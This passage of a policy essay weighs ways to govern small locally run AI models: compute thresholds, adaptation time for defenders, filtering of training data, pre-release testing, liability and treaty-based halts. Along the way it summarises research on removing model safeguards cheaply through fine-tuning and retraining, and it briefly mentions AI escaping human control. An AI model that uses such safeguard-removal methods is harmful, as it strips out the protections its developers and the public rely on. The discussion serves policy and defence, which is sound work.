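If some small models turn out to be dangerous, governments could lower their compute limits. Puri examined what would happen if they did this to limits on how much computing power people can buy or use. The study compared simulated fraud and propaganda campaigns with five ordinary workloads: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation system. Each workload needed more computation than any of the campaigns. The computation for one biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a good deal of normal research and business.

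That result does not carry over directly to training thresholds, which apply to a few developers rather than everyone who uses a computer. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would cover the 30-billion-parameter example and exclude nearly all fine-tuning, but it would also miss an eight-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than about 21 trillion tokens. Regulators would have to lower the threshold roughly sixfold a year to keep covering the same capability, and it would soon reach university projects and small companies.

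Puri considers the reply that limits on computing at least stop attackers from operating on a large scale. Puri accepts this for drone swarms and mass surveillance, where more computation means more harm. The reply is less convincing for propaganda, because the simulated Brexit campaign needed so little computation.

### Pushing use out of sight

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects to restricting access at all. In his view, people who can't get advanced models through auditable channels will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or software on private machines. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, without a matching fall in risk. Restrictions would also hurt some countries more than others. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered graphics processors. Governments elsewhere have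 few ways to get AI they control, and downloading open weights is one of them.

His evidence is indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These findings show that people evade rules, but not that restricting open weights increases misuse. The survey also concerns online services whose operators can still monitor what people do.

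A ceiling would weaken the argument further. If dangerous models needed a data centre, anyone who left a regulated service would have to find another data centre, which is much harder to hide than a laptop. Some might find one in a country with looser rules, which would move some of the risk abroad. Gomes's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. He objects to restriction without supervised alternatives, and he expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users where someone can audit them.

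Gomes's own proposal is to build the controls into the chips. Tamper-resistant hardware would log large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and reduce a chip's functions if its owner missed a regular check-in. Chips already in use would lack these features for years, and Gomes expects persuading manufacturers and governments to be harder than the engineering. A ceiling would let the rules apply to data-centre chips alone, covering more of them each year as operators replaced old equipment. Otherwise, the rules would eventually have to cover gaming cards and laptops too.

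## If local models keep catching up, what can governance still do?

If every frontier ability eventually runs on a home computer, rules for data centres can delay a dangerous ability but can't keep it out of private hands. The rules' value then depends on how governments and companies use the extra time. They can strengthen defences, remove dangerous knowledge from models before release, and hold publishers responsible for their models. They could also try to stop small models from improving, though the drawbacks would be much greater.

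### Why the largest developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as training gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Falling costs have an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model with a given ability, and a performance effect, where the same budget buys a better model. The developers with the largest budgets therefore reach each new ability first, and they usually have better models by the time smaller developers reach it.

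If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor g each year, a developer whose budget is r times smaller reaches it after

years = log r ÷ log g

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model, a start-up has $10 million and a hobbyist has $10,000, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold each year. The start-up can match the company's original model after two years and the hobbyist can match it after five. By then, the company can spend $1 billion on training that would have cost $100 trillion at the start.

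Home users don't wait that long, because published weights let them skip the cost of training. Their wait depends on how soon somebody releases a capable model small enough to run at home.

The performance effect also helps defenders, since a company with a stronger model can look for software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this advantage shrinks if the frontier reaches a ceiling, because smaller developers then catch up. A ceiling only on small models would therefore help defenders. A ceiling on all models would help attackers catch up, though large companies could still run many more copies of their models at once.

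### How much time defenders get

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. Toner accepts that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks easier, but argues that trying to block access indefinitely would fail and damage freedom. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

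Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long the defences take. The table below uses three lags. Two of them, 6 and 12 months, are the ends of the range on benchmarks for models that run on gaming cards. The third, 25 months, is the slower estimate for shrinking a model like GLM-5.2 to fit on one. The table assumes that defenders start work when the ability first appears at the frontier and need two months to find and repair a set of software flaws. The rates at which the repair then spreads are invented. Every two months, half of the ordinary computers still exposed get it. For equipment that is hard to update, such as hospital scanners and factory controllers, half of those still exposed get it every eight months.

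The last column covers DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. The 18 months runs from October 2023, when President Biden's AI executive order called for screening rules, to April 2025, when the rules were due to apply to federally funded buyers.

| Lag | Ordinary computers still exposed | Hard-to-update equipment still exposed | Screening that takes 18 months |
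|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 71% | 12 months late |
| 12 months | 3% | 42% | 6 months late |
| 25 months | under 0.1% | 14% | 7 months early |

Under these assumptions, a year is enough to protect most ordinary computers, but even two years leaves much old equipment open to attack. Eighteen months may be optimistic for screening, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the American screening rules.

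Attackers who can rent servers don't have to wait for a model that fits on a gaming card, so the first row is the relevant one for them. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for large open-weight models and describes it as preparation time for defenders.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with modest delays before open release and better forecasts of dangerous abilities. If defenders predicted an ability six months ahead, a 12-month lag would give them 18 months, just enough for the screening rules. But the buffer can disappear suddenly if someone finds a way to get much more out of models that people have already downloaded. Better software around a model, such as AISLE's scanner, could have that effect.

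### Preparing defences

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend much more work on adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI ability once people have it. Society can make misuse harder to attempt, stop attempts from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. To defend against emails written to trick a particular employee, a company can hide its staff's contact details, train staff to spot such messages, restrict who can open sensitive files, and plant false documents so that a thief can't tell which are real. For attacks on power or water supplies, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup systems, plans for rapid repair and compensation for victims.

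The most direct way to use the buffer in cybersecurity is to give defenders the best models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Uren reports that in June 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a project to make open-source software more secure. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren wants governments to plan for everyone having a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk, and to put more effort into securing computer systems than into guardrails on models.

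Finding flaws faster will not help much where installing the repair is the slow part. Governments could require manufacturers to support equipment for longer, and hospitals could disconnect machines that nobody can update.

Synthesis screening works against biological weapons no matter which model wrote the plan, because it controls materials instead of information. A buyer may still find a supplier that doesn't screen. Toner also lists vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks.

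The buffer has already run out for fraud, and the remaining defences lie outside the model. Banks can delay a first payment to a new recipient, for example, and companies can confirm large transfers by calling a number they already have. Labelling AI-generated content is less promising because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out, people who run an open-weight model themselves can strip out any marking. It would be more reliable for banks, newspapers and officials to prove that their own messages are genuine.

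Most of these measures reduce privacy only slightly, with two exceptions. Synthesis screening gives suppliers more information about their customers. Checking that social media accounts belong to humans, an idea from Bernardi and colleagues' paper, could make it harder to post anonymously. If anything, open research benefits, because a society with better defences can tolerate more open models. Early access favours the companies chosen for it, though open-weight models partly make up for this by letting any defender run and adapt a capable model.

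The most serious criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that defence can keep up, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. In a later MIRI paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defence eventually wins.

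Toner concedes much of this. A buffer may be too short, particularly if several new dangers arrive at once, and Toner does not promise that adaptation will prevent a catastrophe. But Toner argues that long-term restrictions on access would fail too, so work on defences is likely to achieve more. The strength of this argument depends on the hazard.

### Where defence can keep pace

Software security is the most hopeful case, because fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker at once, and defenders have the source code and can use stronger models. Fraud is also manageable, because each successful scam usually takes a limited amount of money and banks can change their checks after a new trick appears.

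Biological threats are much harder to defend against. The human body can't be patched like software, developing and distributing a vaccine takes months, and a single failure could be catastrophic. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Fake nude images are hard to defend against for a different reason. The harm is done once the image spreads, and taking it down repairs only part of that harm.

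Toner's argument excludes the danger that AI systems might escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to tools that others misuse, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. Among misuse risks, the case for restricting access while defences catch up is strongest in biology, because a lag of 6 or 12 months is too short to put even the first layer of defence in place.

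### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also make the models themselves less dangerous. Users can easily train away a model's refusals, so some methods try to suppress the underlying dangerous knowledge in a finished model instead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inventors of these methods often find that they withstand further training on thousands of examples, but that when other researchers attack them, even the best fail after several hundred training steps (updates to the model's weights).

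O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from learning the material at all. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To filter the text, they first used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and passed without further checks. In the full procedure, a small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the web text.

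The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a second version they hid the choices. With the choices hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

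The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the earlier safeguards.

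Ten thousand steps still require little computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the training data would be harder to get, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Producing the datasets and tests behind this experiment cost more than $200,000. Nobody has measured how much good data an attack needs.

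Retrieval is the bigger weakness. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented the models from using the abstract this way. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

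O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could usually find it without the model, so the model adds little. That holds for single facts but less well for long projects, where a novice may not know what to search for. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a field is also bad at searching for information about it, as human novices are, but they knew of no test of this on large models. If they are right, filtering training data would do more to protect against small local models, which already struggle with searches where each query depends on the previous result.

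Filtering training data works better for some dangers than for others. It can remove specialised scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training text. It does not reliably prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because neither requires rare knowledge. Filtering may not suit hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same skills, and a model that knew nothing of software flaws would also be worse at writing secure code. The method of filtering also matters, since one attempt to filter biology failed in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

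Data filtering is improving. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens. Filtering tokens gave a better balance between removing targeted knowledge and keeping the rest, and its advantage grew with model size. The 2026 paper still calls filtering a blunt instrument, because its classifier looks for text on a dangerous subject, and only some of that text teaches a dangerous skill.

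*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls on open-weight developers to build in safeguards that keep working after release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to American open-weight models, paid only when developers deliver models that meet set performance and safety standards. Hedlin also wants the US to share the safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

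Filtering training data doesn't reduce users' privacy, but it makes models less useful to students and to scientists who study diseases, and a strict filter also discards harmless documents. The main objection is that one capable model trained on unfiltered text is enough to defeat the purpose, and people have already downloaded several. But older models will matter less as better ones replace them, and only a few organisations can train a strong base model, so governments would have few developers to persuade. For biology, the drawbacks are small enough that filtering is worth doing even if it stops only less determined attackers.

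### Testing models and holding publishers responsible

Not all developers will filter voluntarily, so governments may want to test the resulting models. A rule for local models would have to depend on what a model can do, because compute thresholds mostly miss small models.

The framework from Tse and colleagues takes this approach. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 and one of the leading open-weight companies. It judges a release by the setting where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope. Better defences can therefore justify more openness. For example, a model that is too risky to publish today might become acceptable once synthesis screening works. The framework also sets stricter limits for open weights than for online services, since nobody can monitor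 or withdraw a published model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case tests of open-weight models, using versions that testers have deliberately trained to be harmful. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous through further training and reported that it stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. A thorough test would also give the model search tools and good agent software, which can raise its abilities without changing its weights.

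Testing costs little compared with training. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated company network, at 100 million tokens each, would cost about $850 even at the price of the most expensive model in its July comparison. Biology trials with human volunteers cost much more, but a developer would need them only for models that did well on cheaper tests.

Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages. A developer could offer a model online first, watch how people misuse it and publish the weights later. Delaying the weights by three months would lengthen the buffer by the same amount.

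Liability would give developers a financial reason to take such precautions. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but a developer that would never have to pay for the damage gains nothing by spending even $1 million on prevention. Gomes argues more generally that legal mechanisms create economic incentives that technical safeguards do not.

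The form of liability matters a great deal for open research. If developers had to pay for any harm their model contributed to, small companies and universities might be unable to get insurance and would stop publishing models. Under a negligence rule, a developer would have to pay only if it skipped reasonable tests or published a model despite a bad test result. Lawmakers could also exempt models that are clearly weaker than those already available.

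Responsibility should extend beyond the original developer to the people who publish modified models and the platforms that host them. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. A law could make anyone who publishes a model with its safeguards disabled liable, and require large platforms to act on warnings. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which model it was derived from, which would help to establish who changed what.

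Neither tests nor liability would require anyone to inspect private computers. But a test before release can't anticipate every later improvement in the software around a model. Liability isn't enough on its own either, because many publishers are abroad or anonymous, and a catastrophe would cost more than any developer could pay. Large platforms, however, do have assets and legal addresses. If they removed a dangerous model, casual users would find it harder to get, although a determined group would still find a copy.

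Gomes has a different objection to singling out open weights. In an experiment he cites, researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Tests based on capability would address this objection if they also covered closed models that customers can fine-tune.

### Stopping the trend

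The most drastic response is to stop AI from improving. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to do this, which the US and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent the creation of an AI that humans can't control, and slowing the spread of misuse would be a side benefit.

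The upper limit would ban training a 30-billion-parameter model on more than about 5.6 trillion tokens, so it would affect new local models as well as frontier ones. It would not affect models people already have, and most fine-tuning would fall below both limits.

A halt would end what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect at the frontier, but it would leave what they call the access effect in place. Local models would keep catching up with the last frontier model as training methods improved, and defenders could no longer count on a stronger model to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that makes AI more efficient. They assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so a safe limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate.

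A gaming card that sustains 200 trillion operations a second is about 40% as fast as an H100 running at half its peak speed. The limit of 16 H100s would therefore shrink to a single gaming card in a little over three years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, this would take about two years. After that, the treaty would work only if governments monitored home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". They present limits on research as the way to avoid such monitoring.

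Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, before they need it. They also ask how far AI can spread before a halt becomes unworkable. One test they suggest for a new model is whether the world could still carry out a halt after the model's weights became public. They leave open what an Off Switch would look like if dangerous work could be done on consumer hardware. A halt on training depends on finding a few large clusters of chips, but once a dangerous model has spread, governments would also have to control its use, on far more machines.

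Limits on research would seriously harm open science. Much of the work that makes local models better is public, and some of it, such as Kim's method for compressing models to 2.5 bits per weight, comes from individuals. The same work makes AI cheaper for schools and hospitals and lets people keep their data at home. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and that the restrictions could be narrow. That may be true of frontier training, but it is much less plausible for compression, fine-tuning and agent software, which far more people can work on.

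Enforcement would also be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation, and was workable only because bombs need enriched uranium. MIRI's proposal depends on a comparable bottleneck, the large clusters of AI chips used for frontier training, but no such bottleneck exists for a 30-billion-parameter model on a memory stick.

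Critics also fear that a treaty with so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligent AI. They acknowledge that no government yet has the political will for their treaty.

The remaining option is to control consumer chips, for example by limiting their memory or making them report what they run. The best argument for this is that local models remove the chance to detect misuse, a point the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes about weapons of mass destruction. But a memory cap would not affect the cards and 128 GB desktops that people already own, and buyers could combine several weaker cards. Mandatory reporting would put ordinary users under surveillance. Toner considers chip controls useless for stopping someone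 with eight graphics cards in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build a frontier cluster. MIRI's researchers also oppose monitoring home computers, so the idea has little support even among people who want strong controls.

### Measures that make sense with or without a ceiling

Limits on efficiency research and consumer chips would be justified only if small models were going to become dangerous. If the ceiling on capability density is low, these limits would sacrifice privacy and useful science without any benefit. Several of the other measures would help either way, because criminals can already rent servers and run open-weight models that are too large for a home computer.

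Faster software repairs and longer support for old equipment protect against attackers whatever model they use, and even if they use none. Synthesis screening would also catch a skilled biologist who never used AI. Removing hazardous biology from training text costs little at any model size, and tests on deliberately altered copies of a model would show whether its release needed further precautions, whatever its size. Screening is likely to take longer to put in place than the shortest lags between frontier and local models, so governments should not wait for proof that local models can help to make a weapon.

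Governments also need to know how much time they have. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with shocks from advanced AI, which would show where defences are weakest. No matching measurement exists for attackers, because the published tests on simulated networks used models too large for a home computer. AISI already has the networks and could test the best model that runs on a gaming card every few months. The results would show defenders how long local models take to match frontier models at cyberattacks. If scores stopped rising despite better training and software, that would be the first direct evidence of a ceiling on a dangerous ability.
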